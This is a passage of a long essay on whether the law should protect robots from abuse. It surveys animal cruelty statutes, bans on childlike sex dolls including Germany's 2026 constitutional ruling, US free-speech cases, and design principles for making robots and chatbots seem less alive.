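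An 1829 New York statute made it a misdemeanour to maliciously kill or wound another person's horse, ox or sheep, which protected property. It also forbade people to cruelly beat or torture such an animal, even if they owned it. A law against abusing robots would likewise apply to owners, so it would need a reason strong enough to justify limiting what people may do with their own machines.

### Harm and distaste

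Sweeney thinks no such reason exists. She relies on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Beating a robot doesn't harm the robot, so a ban would have to prevent some indirect harm to people. She adds that restricting freedom is itself a kind of harm, so a legislature that bans robot abuse on a guess does definite harm to prevent harm that may never happen.

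She uses examples to separate indirect harm from mere distaste. Many people dislike heavy tattoos and unusual piercings, but a liberal society doesn't ban them for adults. It tolerates a little swearing in public, though someone who swears loudly and repeatedly near children may be charged with disturbing the peace. It forbids public urination and indecency because, she thinks, they plausibly do significant indirect harm. She finds no comparable case against harming robots, since onlookers know that nobody is in pain.

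Her examples don't separate harm from distaste as neatly as she needs. It is hard to say what harm a naked man does in a park beyond embarrassing or disgusting the people who see him. If their discomfort counts as harm, so might the discomfort of people who watch someone beat a whimpering robot. If it doesn't, indecency laws already punish conduct for being distasteful. Mill himself allowed the state to forbid some acts in public, as offences against decency, that it should leave alone in private. His principle is a serious obstacle to banning robot abuse at home, but less so in public.

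Mill also supported laws against cruelty to animals, and he rejected the complaint that such laws interfered with domestic life. His position was consistent because he thought animals were victims who needed protection. People who accept the habits argument cannot defend laws protecting robots in this way, because they do not regard robots as victims.

Sweeney also worries, on practical grounds, that legal protection would burden a field that needs innovation. Robots such as PARO are useful where a live animal would be risky, for instance with dementia patients. The burden would depend on the law. A ban on torturing robots for fun would hardly affect a care home, but rules modelled on animal welfare law might leave staff unsure whether they may wipe a robot's memory or let a confused patient keep throwing it. Sweeney doesn't say which rules she has in mind, but her worry counts more against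 broad protection than against a narrow ban.

She doesn't want people to approve of robot abuse, and she regards legal restriction as the most extreme way of discouraging it. Flattery is closer to her view than he seems, because he uses "law" to include informal social norms that carry real weight. On his own terms, his argument could succeed if people simply frowned on robot abuse.

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles from 2018, is similarly mild. It says that AI development should not encourage cruelty towards robots designed to resemble humans or animals. This clause appears under the principle of solidarity, alongside others about human relationships, which suggests a human-centred rationale. The declaration isn't legally binding, and the clause is about what developers encourage, so it gives courts no basis for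 fining someone who mistreats their own robot.

### What the first cruelty laws were for

Animal law is a historical test of whether concern for human morals can support legal protection. In 1809 Lord Erskine introduced a bill against cruelty to animals in the British Parliament. In its preamble he called such cruelty unjust and immoral. He also warned that it set a bad example, which is Levy's worry, and that it hardened the heart, which is Kant's. The House of Lords passed the bill, but the Commons rejected it.

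In 1822 Parliament passed a law that forbade people to beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep wantonly and cruelly. It made no exception for private places. An act of 1835 extended protection to dogs and other domestic animals, and penalised people who kept pits for animal fights. Parliament justified the rule on pits by their effects on people, saying that the pits annoyed the neighbourhood and corrupted the morals of those who went to them.

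The French law of 1850 was narrower, punishing only people who mistreated domestic animals in public. The penalty was a fine of five to fifteen francs and sometimes a few days in jail. A carter could be punished for flogging his horse in the street, but not for flogging it inside a stable. France dropped the publicity requirement in 1959. In 1976 it recognised animals as sentient beings and required owners to keep them in conditions that suit their species' biological needs.

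In 1836 the US state of Massachusetts listed cruelty to animals among offences against chastity, morality and decency, but didn't limit the offence to public acts. American judges later gave more than one reason for such laws. In the 1880s the Supreme Court of Mississippi held that the state's statute protected animals as creatures that feel and suffer, whatever they were worth to their owners. In 1896 the Supreme Court of Colorado said that the state's law was meant both to protect animals and to preserve public morals.

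Concern for public morals has supported cruelty laws, including some that applied in private, but it explains the law's later growth less well. Since 2007, people responsible for an animal in England and Wales have had to take reasonable steps to meet its needs, such as a suitable diet. If a dog starves in a locked shed because its owner forgot it, no passer-by is shocked, and the natural reason for making this neglect an offence is that the dog suffers.

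Early animal cruelty laws are a weaker precedent for protecting robots than they seem, because they could also be defended for the animals' sake. A member of Parliament who doubted that flogging horses led to flogging people could still vote to spare the horses, but someone with the same doubt about robots would have no reason to vote for their protection unless the abuse harmed people in some other way.

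### Violence in the street

One such harm is the distress of onlookers. In *Should violence against robots be banned?* (2022), the legal scholar Kamil Mamak uses it to argue for banning violence against robots in public while permitting it in private. Mamak doubts that legislators will soon agree on whether robots matter morally, and thinks the evidence that violent games cause violence is too weak to support a ban. A law on public conduct can avoid both questions.

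Polish law, Mamak's example, already punishes indecent acts and indecent words in public, and it forbids drinking alcohol in public outside permitted places. People may do all these things at home. The law restricts them in public because they make other people uncomfortable, and Mamak argues that violence against robots does the same. Mamak's proposed offence reads roughly: "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." The punishment would be a reprimand or a fine, with no criminal record, and the offence would not cover accidents or artistic performances.

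"Life-like" means resembling a human or an animal. Mamak prefers this test to Darling's category of social robots, because a passer-by can see what a robot looks like but often can't tell whether it has a social role. A sophisticated robot that looked like a loaf of bread would get no protection, since kicking it would upset hardly anyone.

Few of the famous incidents would fall under this offence. Property law already covers hitchBOT. K5, a security robot that a drunk person knocked down and kicked in California in 2019, is a smooth, tapering machine on wheels and doesn't look much like a living thing. Most people upset by the kicking of Spot saw it on video, and Mamak's proposal doesn't cover showing such footage. The young woman in Brisbane who kicked a robot dog in the head fits the offence better, though even she might say she was protesting.

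It is also unclear whether enough people would be offended. In 1992 the Polish Supreme Court described an indecent act as one that sharply contradicts accepted norms and causes widespread disapproval, disgust, anger and indignation. Some people react that way to robot abuse, but one viewer who watched someone break the legs off a mechanical spider felt nothing because "its a robot". Mamak cites a survey in which online users mostly opposed rights for robots and AI but supported protecting them from cruelty. Mamak accepts that legislators would need more research before acting.

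Even if Mamak's proposed offence is justified, the habits argument calls for a different law. A man who beats his robot every night at home may harden himself as much as one who does it in a park. Levy was worried about children who see their parents hit a robot, which is most likely to happen at home. A single kick in the street would be punishable even though it forms no habit. Mamak's proposal would protect people from an unpleasant sight, and any benefit to their characters would be incidental.

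### Dolls that look like children

Legislators have gone much further with sex dolls that resemble children. Many places now make it a crime to own one, even if the owner never shows it to anyone. According to Kentucky Lantern's *Ban on child sex dolls, using AI to make child porn* (2024), a Kentucky bill defined such a doll as a "doll, mannequin or robot" with childlike features that is intended for sexual gratification. The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension (2025), which urged Minnesota to pass a ban, noted that Washington, Utah and South Dakota also have them.

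Supporters of bans on child sex dolls often use the habits argument, though few of them cite Kant. Reason's *Florida Makes Possessing Child Sex Dolls a Felony* quotes the sponsor of Florida's ban, who said that the dolls, like child pornography, lower the inhibitions of child predators. KJZZ's *Hobbs signs into law a ban on child sex dolls* (2023) reports that the sponsor of Arizona's 2023 ban called the dolls "a gateway" to abusing a real child. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether the dolls help or hinder paedophilia. Arizona treats the offence as more serious if the doll resembles an actual child. This suggests a further reason for the ban, because that child could object to the doll even if its owner never abused anyone.

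The Conversation's *Child sex dolls and robots* explains that owning a child-like sex doll is still not a crime in Britain, though prosecutors used an 1876 law against importing obscene articles to convict a man in 2017 for importing one. A bill now before Parliament would make owning one a crime in England and Wales, with up to five years in prison. It passed its first Commons vote without debate, according to LBC's *Ban on child-like sex dolls a step closer after first vote*. The UK Parliament's *Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill* (2026) page shows that it went through committee proceedings in October 2026 and had not become law by early November.

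In the UK government's *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls* (2026), the children's charity NSPCC says that there is no comprehensive evidence that the dolls prevent abuse, and that using them could desensitise adults. Other charities worry less about individual users than about a culture that comes to tolerate sexualising children. Each worry needs its own evidence, because the open sale of these dolls could make other people take abuse less seriously even if using one did not make the user more dangerous.

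Finding a child-like sex doll may also alert the police to other offences. Wrigley, Lark and Berry (2026), in *Child-like sex dolls are being stopped at Australia's border*, describe each seizure as an opportunity to prevent real abuse. Britain's National Crime Agency has reported that in 75% of cases where the discovery of a doll led to a search, officers also found child abuse images. This is a good reason to investigate people who import such dolls, but it doesn't show that the dolls make anyone worse. Similarly, finding that a man beats his dog doesn't show that beating it taught him to hit his children.

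Britain has accepted a similar argument about pornography. Since 6 November 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess realistic pornography in which adults pretend to be under 16. The performers may be consenting adults, so the ban needs a reason other than protecting them. In Wells's *UK government to ban porn depicting strangulation and incest from November*, the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones defends the wider set of new offences by saying that pornography can shape people's idea of a healthy relationship, especially among the young.

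### Germany's highest court and private use

In 2026 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the state may punish someone for what he does alone with an object that feels nothing. Since July 2021, making or selling childlike sex dolls has been punishable in Germany by up to five years in prison, and buying or owning them by up to three. Two men argued that the law violated their right to sexual self-determination. The court rejected their complaints by six votes to two.

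German constitutional law recognises a core of private life, normally including sexual acts, that the state may not enter, however good its reasons. But according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints challenging criminal law provisions* (2026), the majority reasons that this protection ends where a sexual act encroaches on someone else's self-determination or physical integrity. Legislators were allowed to assume that using a doll may increase the risk that its owner will abuse a child. On that assumption, even secret use affects other people, so the state may weigh it against their interests.

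The majority then found the ban proportionate. It accepted the aims of keeping users from losing their inhibitions and preventing society from gradually coming to see sexual acts with children as normal. It admitted that studies point both ways and that legislators could not presume a harmful effect in most users. But it held that legislators could choose a ban while the evidence was unclear, because children's safety is so important and the state has a duty to protect it.

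This ruling provides most of what a law based on the habits argument would need. The court accepted that the state may punish private conduct with an unfeeling object because that conduct might change how a person treats others. It held that legislators could reasonably assume dolls have this effect, but did not find that they do.

The evidence on childlike sex dolls remains thin. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's full order, *Sexpuppen mit kindlichem Erscheinungsbild* (2026), reviews studies that appeared after the ban. In 2022, Harper and Lievesley found no sign that owners of childlike dolls were at greater risk of abusing children, but also no specific evidence that the dolls protected children. In 2026, the same researchers suggested that fictional materials, including dolls, might make abuse less likely. Other researchers analysed statements from 40 people affected by the ban. These people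 described more problematic behaviour since the ban, such as going back to images of abuse, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Was für und gegen ein Verbot von Kindersexpuppen spricht*.

People who have lost something they wanted have a motive to say that the loss made them worse. Johannes Fuß, one of the researchers, also thinks the evidence that dolls protect children is weak. He told a news agency that some users say they lost interest in real people, but that nobody knows whether those users were likely to abuse a child in the first place (inSüdthüringen, *Was für und gegen ein Verbot von Kindersexpuppen spricht*).

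Because the dolls' effect on abuse is uncertain, the court's appeal to the importance of children can't show which policy is better. A ban protects children if dolls make some men more dangerous, but it endangers children if dolls divert some men from abuse. The majority's best reply is that it was only checking whether the legislators' choice was defensible, and judges have no better evidence than legislators do.

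Thomas Offenloch, one of the dissenting judges, wrote that the ban legislated morality without a sufficient rational basis. He saw a clear boundary between using a doll alone and assaulting a child, because going from one to the other takes a further and generally voluntary decision. Nozick drew the same kind of line between animals and persons. The need for a further decision doesn't settle the matter, because people also choose to drive after drinking, and drinking still makes that choice more likely. It is harder to answer Offenloch's complaint that legislators had made no serious effort to consult experts on whether the dolls lowered inhibitions at all.

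Offenloch also objected that the majority had combined two reasons that were inadequate separately. Combining reasons can be legitimate, because two risks that are each slightly too small to justify a ban may be large enough together. But Offenloch's view was closer to saying that there was no good reason to believe in either risk, in which case combining them does not help justify a ban.

Supporters of the habits argument could not easily extend the ruling to a man who kicks his robot dog. The court considered conduct that closely resembles the crime legislators feared, which is among the gravest there are. Most of the harm that researchers have measured after people dealt with machines consists of harsher judgements and colder emails. The milder the harm, the better the evidence a legislature should have before it regulates what people do at home. A robot built to look and cry like a child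 being beaten would be a closer parallel.

The ruling is more helpful on how to define the protected or forbidden object, a problem critics raise against both kinds of law. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that an objective observer can judge whether a doll is clearly childlike from features such as its size, its body and any voice it has. Applying Mamak's term "life-like" requires a similar judgement, though the term covers a much wider range of things.

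### When the state has to prove harm

American courts have been less willing to accept indirect harm as a reason for a law, at least when the law restricts speech. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that appeared to show children but were made without real ones. The government had argued that such images strengthen abusers' desires. The court held that the state may not ban speech merely because it tends to encourage crime.

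In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down, by seven votes to two, a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. California had relied on psychological studies that linked the games to aggression. Justice Scalia wrote for the court that the studies showed at best a correlation between violent entertainment and tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. One of California's experts had found effects of about the same size from television and said that Bugs Bunny cartoons could produce them too. Because the law restricted speech, California had to prove that the games caused harm, and ambiguous evidence was not enough.

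Justice Breyer dissented, partly because he thought the court should defer to elected legislators when experts disagree. The German majority reasoned in essentially the same way fifteen years later. The Supreme Court of Canada had taken a middle course in *R. v. Butler* (1992), when it upheld a law against obscenity. It required only a reasonable basis for fearing that obscene material causes harm, not proof that it does.

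Beating a robot is usually conduct, not speech, so *Brown* would not stop an American state from banning it. A court would probably ask only whether legislators had some rational basis for the law, though it might require a stronger justification if the defendant had smashed the robot on stage or at a demonstration. If the state had to prove the habits argument, it would do no better than California, which could not prove its case in *Brown*. The research on robots is thinner than the research on video games was in 2011.

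### Punishing a wrong that harms nobody

John Danaher's argument in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* (2017) does not need such proof. He asks whether the law should punish people who use robots to imitate these crimes, even if doing so never makes them more dangerous, and tentatively answers yes. He argues that the criminal law may sometimes punish conduct because it is wrong, whether or not it harms others. He thinks imitating rape or child sexual abuse with a robot is wrong because the user either wants the real thing or is disturbingly insensitive to what the act means to other people.

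This is close to the character argument with a penalty added, but it covers only acts whose meaning is clear and appalling. A man who kicks a robot dog because it tripped him doesn't necessarily want to hurt a real dog, and he isn't mocking the victims of a terrible crime.

Liberals reject the claim that wrongness is enough. The German lawyer Jenny Lederer, who criticised the doll ban at a parliamentary hearing, says that it ultimately punishes fantasies and that "no child is harmed, none endangered". She was attacking the German statute, but her objection applies even more directly to Danaher, because he does not rely on danger to children. A defender of his view might answer that the law already punishes a man who secretly films a woman undressing, even if she never finds out and suffers nothing. But that man has wronged a particular woman, while the owner of a robot modelled on no one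 in particular has not obviously wronged anyone.

In a later article, *Regulating Child Sex Robots* (2019), Danaher considered the roboticist Ronald Arkin's suggestion that such robots might be used to treat paedophiles as methadone is used to treat heroin addicts. He thought there was a case for restricting the robots unless researchers had a reasonable prospect of testing this idea, and he doubted that they did. The more optimistic studies in the German court's review came later, but they rely on what users report, so they don't remove his doubt.

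### From torture to repair

A legislature that wanted to protect robots would have to decide which harms to protect them from. Even a ban on torturing robots in private would be hard to enforce, since neighbours who heard the cries might think they came from a film. Mamak cites a warning from Brożek and Jakubiec, made about legal responsibility for machines, that a law too far from ordinary ways of thinking remains "law in books".

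Every robot eventually wears out, so protecting robots from destruction would force owners to store them forever. The human-centred arguments support objections at most to the manner of destruction. They might justify condemning someone who burns a screaming robot at a party, but not someone who takes it to a recycling centre. Switching a robot off is even less objectionable. People do hesitate when a robot pleads with them, but a law requiring them to obey could be dangerous if the robot was faulty.

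Some owners would grieve for a broken companion robot, and a law could help them by making manufacturers sell spare parts. But that would be a consumer's right rather than a robot's claim to repair, since an owner who had tired of the robot could leave it broken.

The law can protect even animals without giving them standing to sue. In 2022 an Oregon appeals court held that a neglected horse called Justice could not sue his former owner, though the state had already convicted her of neglect. Prosecutors could likewise enforce a law against robot abuse without the robot having to sue.

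The table shows which legal protections each argument would support. The entries for the habits argument assume that abusing robots makes people treat humans substantially worse, which researchers have not yet shown.

| Protection | Habits argument | Character argument | Public offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From torture in public | Yes, since it may harden the abuser and set a bad example | Condemns those who enjoy it, but supports a penalty only if vice alone can justify one | Yes, if enough people find it seriously upsetting |
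| From torture in private | Yes, but the harm must be grave enough to justify intruding on private life | The same as in public, since the vice doesn't depend on an audience | No, because nobody has to see it |
| From destruction | Only where people regularly destroy robots in a cruel way | Only where someone enjoys the robot's apparent suffering | Only where the destruction is violent and in public |
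| From being switched off | No, because it normally involves no cruelty | No, because owners have ordinary reasons for doing it | No, because it rarely upsets onlookers |
| A claim to repair | No, because leaving a machine broken isn't abuse | No, because neglecting a machine need not show cruelty | No, though a council might remove a broken robot from the street |
| Standing to sue | No, because prosecutors can protect the public | No, because the fault lies in the abuser and the robot has no complaint | No, because the people offended are human |

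## Whether human interests are better served by other means

A law against abusing robots takes effect only after somebody has built and sold them. Flattery defends the habits argument against most of its critics, but he thinks this is a problem for it. If lifelike robots put people's moral habits at risk, the simplest way to protect people is to build fewer of these robots.

### Fewer robots to abuse

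Flattery's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The habits argument aims to protect humans, and it protects robots only as a means to that end.
2. Lifelike robots are a new source of risk to humans, and they exist only because people choose to build them.
3. Building fewer of them would reduce the risk more effectively than building them and then forbidding people to abuse them.
4. It would also spare society a new and probably contentious kind of law.
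5. So people should make robots look and act as little as possible as if they could feel, unless stronger moral reasons count against doing so.

He calls this conclusion the "Minimize Sentient Appearance" principle. Supporters of the habits argument can hardly reject it, because they hold that people ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to treat humans badly. If beating lifelike robots has that effect, so does filling homes with lifelike robots that some owners will beat. Anderson has even weaker grounds for rejecting it, since she wanted people to act on any chance of harm.

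Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells 10,000 lifelike robots and 500 of the owners regularly beat theirs. A ban on abuse that deterred half of them would leave 250 people hardening themselves. If the company instead followed the design principle and sold only 1,000 lifelike robots to similar buyers, with no ban, about 50 would. But another 9,000 people would go without a lifelike robot, and about 8,550 of them would not have beaten it regularly. The ban mostly restricts people who want to hit robots, whereas the design principle also deprives people who would have been kind to them.

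Kant had no such option with dogs. As Flattery puts it, people are stuck with animals but have a choice about robots. (This is truer of wolves than of pugs, which people have bred partly for their looks.)

The principle depends on the same unproven claim about spillover as the argument it comes from. If abusing robots doesn't make people worse, making robots plainer removes no danger. Plainer robots might also do harm. In experiments by Tey and colleagues, people were curter with a partner they took for an AI, and then judged a human more harshly. Experiments by Kim and McGill suggest instead that plainer robots are safer, because humanlike machines lowered people's regard for humans. Flattery's third step is therefore plausible for the harm he has in mind, which comes from overriding pity, but it may not hold for every way machines affect manners.

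### Lifting the curtain

A milder rule already existed when Flattery wrote. In September 2010 two British research councils brought together people from technology, law, the arts and the social sciences, who drafted five rules for those who design, sell and use robots. The rules appeared online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) formally published them in *Principles of Robotics*. The fourth rule is that robots are manufactured artefacts whose machine nature should be transparent, and that nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users.

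The drafters accepted, in their commentary on the EPSRC principles of robotics, that robot toys may comfort people who can't keep a pet, and that it is sometimes desirable for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence. But they worried that once an owner had become attached to a robot, its manufacturer could claim that it had needs or desires and charge the owner's family for meeting them. They therefore held that anyone who deals with a robot should have a way to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. They suggested a visible bar code or a public register, and admitted that this rule was the hardest to word. Joanna Bryson (2016), a computer scientist and one of the drafters, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the academics present were strikingly unanimous in seeing robots' "charismatic nature" as the greatest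 moral hazard they pose.

Flattery points out that a robot with a see-through panel over its circuits would satisfy this rule but not his. The panel corrects people's beliefs about the robot, but he is concerned with their reactions to it, and the panel doesn't stop the robot from whimpering. The choice between the two rules depends on the earlier dispute about beliefs and feelings. If Sweeney is right that people's beliefs keep harm to robots from affecting how they treat each other, transparency is enough. If Flattery is right, transparency prevents fraud but does little for people's habits. There is a good case for the British rule either way, because a family can lose its savings to a manipulative toy whether or not anyone mistreats it.

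### Bryson on robots as property

Bryson has also made the best-known case against treating robots like people at all. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), she argues that robots should be "servants you own", a less alarming thesis than the title suggests. She thinks people have limited time and attention for relationships, and already spend too much of both on radio, television and games that imitate company. Socialising with a robot may take time away from a neighbour. Institutions can make a similar mistake when they let a machine take the blame for its operators' decisions. Bryson also thinks that calling a machine a person devalues real people.

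Bryson puts most of the responsibility on those who build robots. She argues that they should make robots to which owners owe nothing, by backing up each robot's memory off-site and mass-producing its body, so that nobody has to hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a fire. They should also avoid a human shape if they can, and give owners access to the program as well as the friendly interface. A robot might reasonably detect and report ill-treatment, but she sees no reason to make it suffer to do so. In a later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she concludes that people are obliged not to build AI to which they would have obligations.

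A supporter of the habits argument can accept nearly all of this. Bryson's objection is much stronger against a duty to look after robots than against a duty not to torture them, since not torturing a robot costs no money and takes no time away from other people. Her claim about time is also empirical. Someone who chats to a robot at two in the morning might not have called a friend instead, and Bryson herself allows that isolated people's attachment to robots might be a net benefit to them and to society.

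She compares abusing a robot to damaging a car or a piano, which is wasteful but breaks no duty to the object. Flattery notes that she doesn't consider whether the abuse might coarsen the owner. Her design advice would reduce that risk anyway, because owners would have less reason to pity a robot that doesn't look human. But her title could work against her advice. Cappuccio and colleagues feared that owners of obedient robots would learn to expect the same obedience from people, and encouraging owners to think of themselves as masters seems unlikely to help.

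### Who gains from talk of robot rights

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, agree with Bryson that human welfare should come first, but reject the word "slave". They argue that only humans can be dehumanised, so calling robots slaves already humanises them. They think people live through their bodies and among other people, and that machines are instruments in those lives, never participants in their own right. On this view, neither granting nor denying robots rights makes sense.

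"Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead" objects mainly that philosophers discuss imaginary sentient machines while real machines harm people who have little power to object. It cites biased software in policing and medicine, badly paid workers who label the images from which AI systems learn, and the Roomba, which can map its owner's home. Its most telling example is Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who described in 2019 how a delivery robot had blocked the ramp she needed to get off the road. The paper says it is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim" to ask whether banning the robot would infringe its rights.

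Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale think that holding machines responsible lets the companies that make and sell them avoid responsibility. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), they warn that ideas of robot rights could shield today's AI and robotics from legal accountability. They consider corporate rights, not human rights, the closest analogy to robot rights, according to the We Robot conference page *Abeba Birhane* (2021).

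OpenGlobalRights' *The flawed case against more-than-human rights* answers that people once used the fear that rights are in fixed supply to exclude groups whose rights nobody now disputes. Recognising a new right need not cancel an old one, and courts can settle conflicts between them. The paper adds that democratic politics, not scholars, should decide which problems deserve attention. These arguments are persuasive about rights but less persuasive about legislative time, which is limited. A committee that spends a day on cruelty to robot dogs can't spend that day on delivery robots that block ramps.

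Defenders of the habits argument have a better reply: it has always concerned human welfare. A rule against torturing robots for fun would not give the delivery robot a claim to the ramp, just as cruelty laws do not give a dog the right to block a doorway. The rule also would not excuse the company that put the robot there. The complaint about accountability applies to proposals to make robots legal persons, because a robot could then take the blame. But even a modest rule might suit some manufacturers, since a firm that sells a robot as a friend would welcome a law requiring customers to treat it like one.

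Birhane and van Dijk concede part of the habits argument. They discuss Milgram's original obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to a man who was really an actor. The actor was unharmed, but one volunteer was worried enough to check the death notices in the local paper. They say that, similarly, a robot treated as a slave suffers no injustice, but the person who becomes a slave owner might be a victim, and so might society. The analogy is imperfect, since Milgram's volunteers thought the man was in pain and robot owners know that the machine isn't. Still, Birhane and van Dijk's conclusion about habits is close to Darling's, and they disagree with her mainly about whether "rights" is the right word and whether the subject deserves much time.

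### When a lifelike robot helps

Flattery's principle allows exceptions, and he expects some in health care, where a robot may need to seem alive to comfort anyone. He also suggests that lifelike robots could improve some people's character when nothing else would work. Sweeney's worry that legal protection would burden useful robots also applies to design rules, perhaps more strongly, because a strict rule could keep a robot like PARO from being made at all.

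There is some evidence that PARO, a robotic seal, helps. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Over ten weeks, some residents had regular sessions with PARO, others had sessions with a PARO whose robotic functions were switched off, and the rest received their usual care. PARO did better than usual care at improving mood and reducing agitation. Its only advantage over the switched-off version was that residents engaged with it more.

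A soft toy may therefore provide much of the benefit without moving or crying. This supports Flattery, because a care home could often choose the toy instead. But talking to a robot seal may matter a great deal to a resident who seldom speaks, and the risk is small. Staff can watch how people handle the robot, and few residents are likely to become cruel because of it. The harder problem in a dementia ward is honesty. Some residents may not understand that PARO is a machine, or may forget soon after being told, so being able to check what it is does little for them. A relative or nurse has to check on their behalf.

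The evidence for children is weaker. In 2018 Brian Scassellati and colleagues reported on 12 children with autism who played social games at home with a robot for a month. The children got better at sharing attention with adults, even when the robot was absent. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from extra practice with parents or from the novelty of taking part.

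If the result holds up, it is an example of welcome spillover. A critic who accepts that children can carry good habits from robots to people has less reason to dismiss the idea that they could carry over bad ones. Supporters who fear the bad habits should also consider the good ones when deciding whether to remove a robot's face. Neither study measured what happens to people who mistreat such robots, so the studies show what benefits a ban on lifelike features might remove, but not what harm it would prevent.

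Bryson notes that robots could still provide some benefits without a humanlike body, including physical support for frail people, tutoring, and reminders for people with poor memories. The best candidates for an exception are therefore robots that work *because* they seem alive. It would be fair to ask a manufacturer seeking an exception to test its robot against a version with the lifelike features turned off.

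### Systems that seem conscious

In 2025 this argument about design moved from robots to chatbots. That August, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind, published an essay about what he called "seemingly conscious AI". It was reprinted under his slogan, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025). In passages that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Suleyman says that developers should minimise "markers of consciousness". He says an AI should present itself only as an AI, and should not claim to feel shame or jealousy or trigger people's empathy by saying that it suffers.

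Suleyman's instructions are almost the same as Flattery's, but Flattery fears that people will mistreat lifelike machines and become callous, while Suleyman fears that people will treat them too well, by campaigning for AI rights and even citizenship. Making machines less lifelike would address both worries, so it is easier to agree on than a law protecting robots, which Suleyman would presumably see as a step towards what he wants to prevent.

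The proposal may be hard to carry out, however. In an IBM article, Francesca Rossi sees merit in it but warns that an illusion of personhood can arise unintentionally. Developers add natural language, memory and empathy because each is useful, and together they make a system seem conscious. A company can easily delete "I feel" from a chatbot's replies, but removing its memory of last week's conversation would make it a worse assistant.

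Suleyman (2025), in *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, calls the debate over whether AI could really be conscious a distraction, because the illusion of consciousness is what matters in the near term. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, think designers can't avoid the question. They propose that an artificial system should prompt emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status. Under this policy, designers shouldn't give a system that feels nothing a face that inspires deep sympathy, or make a system that does feel look like an appliance.

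People "overshoot" when they respond to a system as if it mattered more than it does, and "undershoot" when they respond as if it mattered less. A parent overshoots by buying luxury features for a chatbot companion with money that should have paid for a child's emergency dental care. To illustrate undershooting, Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a system with the inner life of an adult human, housed in a bland box. It longs to live, but it can only display a notice that deleting the program will cancel its tasks, with a choice of Y or N. Many users would press Y for a trivial reason, even if someone had told them about the system's inner life.

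"The Emotional Alignment Design Policy", by Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo, opposes designs that lead people to feel more for a machine than its moral status warrants. It cites as a further reason Kate Darling's argument that mistreating lifelike robots could make people crueler to living beings, though it says only research can settle whether this happens. A label reading "I am not sentient" would not fully satisfy the policy, because a user might believe the label and still be moved by the robot's face. The policy makes an exception for fiction and role-play if people's ordinary attitudes return afterwards. For example, a woman may weep for a companion character in the evening, as long as her feelings the next day reflect what she knows about it.

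For systems that certainly feel nothing, this policy and Flattery's principle give much the same advice. They differ when experts disagree about whether a system can feel. Flattery's principle assumes that the robot isn't sentient, so applying it to a robot that might be sentient would mean hiding the only signs by which people could tell that something was wrong. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest instead that the signs should be stronger the more likely a system is to matter, with more faces and voices for the likelier ones. The aim is to leave users suitably unsure whether a system matters, rather than confident that it matters a moderate amount.

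It is unclear how to design a face that makes people suitably unsure about a robot's moral status. Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose mixing familiar features with strange ones, such as a voice with a face that keeps changing shape, but admit that users might find the result repellent. Adding signs of feeling to a doubtful case also increases the risk described in the habits argument, because people will meet more machines that whimper and may learn to ignore them. Protecting an AI can also conflict with limiting the signs of feeling it gives. Anthropic's decision to let Claude leave cruel conversations is an easy precaution in case Claude has moral status, but it also gives people a reason to think Claude minds the cruelty, which is the sort of impression Suleyman wants developers to avoid.

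### After the robots arrive

Flattery describes his principle as a *prior* reason, one to act on before lifelike robots become common. Chatbots that talk like people are already common, so it is too late to do this for them. Some users already regard theirs as friends or partners, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe people who have given up human relationships or spent large sums for their chatbots. Lifelike robots are still much rarer in homes, so the advice is more timely for them.

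One of Flattery's two reasons for preferring less lifelike design to legal protection is much weaker once lifelike robots are in wide use. He thought a law protecting robots would be new and disruptive, and so bad for social stability. But if millions of people had grown used to lifelike companions, removing the companions' voices and faces might be more disruptive than the law. His other reason, that fewer lifelike machines mean less risk, would still apply to new ones.

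The change would also be difficult for one company to make alone. Schwitzgebel and Sebo warn that some firms profit from increasing emotional engagement, while others gain from reducing it, for instance to avoid regulation. A firm that made its companion plainer might lose customers to a rival that didn't, without protecting anyone's habits. A rule for all firms would solve that problem but restrict what adults may buy. Schwitzgebel and Sebo tentatively suggest allowing the sale of misleadingly lifelike systems to adults if they carry clear labels, and banning their sale to children. They would consider stricter rules if the harm to third parties became significant. The rule about children fits Levy's concern better than a ban on private abuse does, because inspectors can check what a shop sells far more easily than what a parent does at home.

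Software lets designers change a product's behaviour after it is sold, which they could never do with traditional toys. A company can update how a chatbot talks, and it could stop a robot dog from whining in the same way, though an update can't change the dog's shape. Owners who have grown fond of the old behaviour may feel they have lost a companion, so a setting they control would be kinder than a compulsory update. A parent whose son keeps kicking the robot dog to hear it cry could then turn off the crying and see whether he still kicks it.
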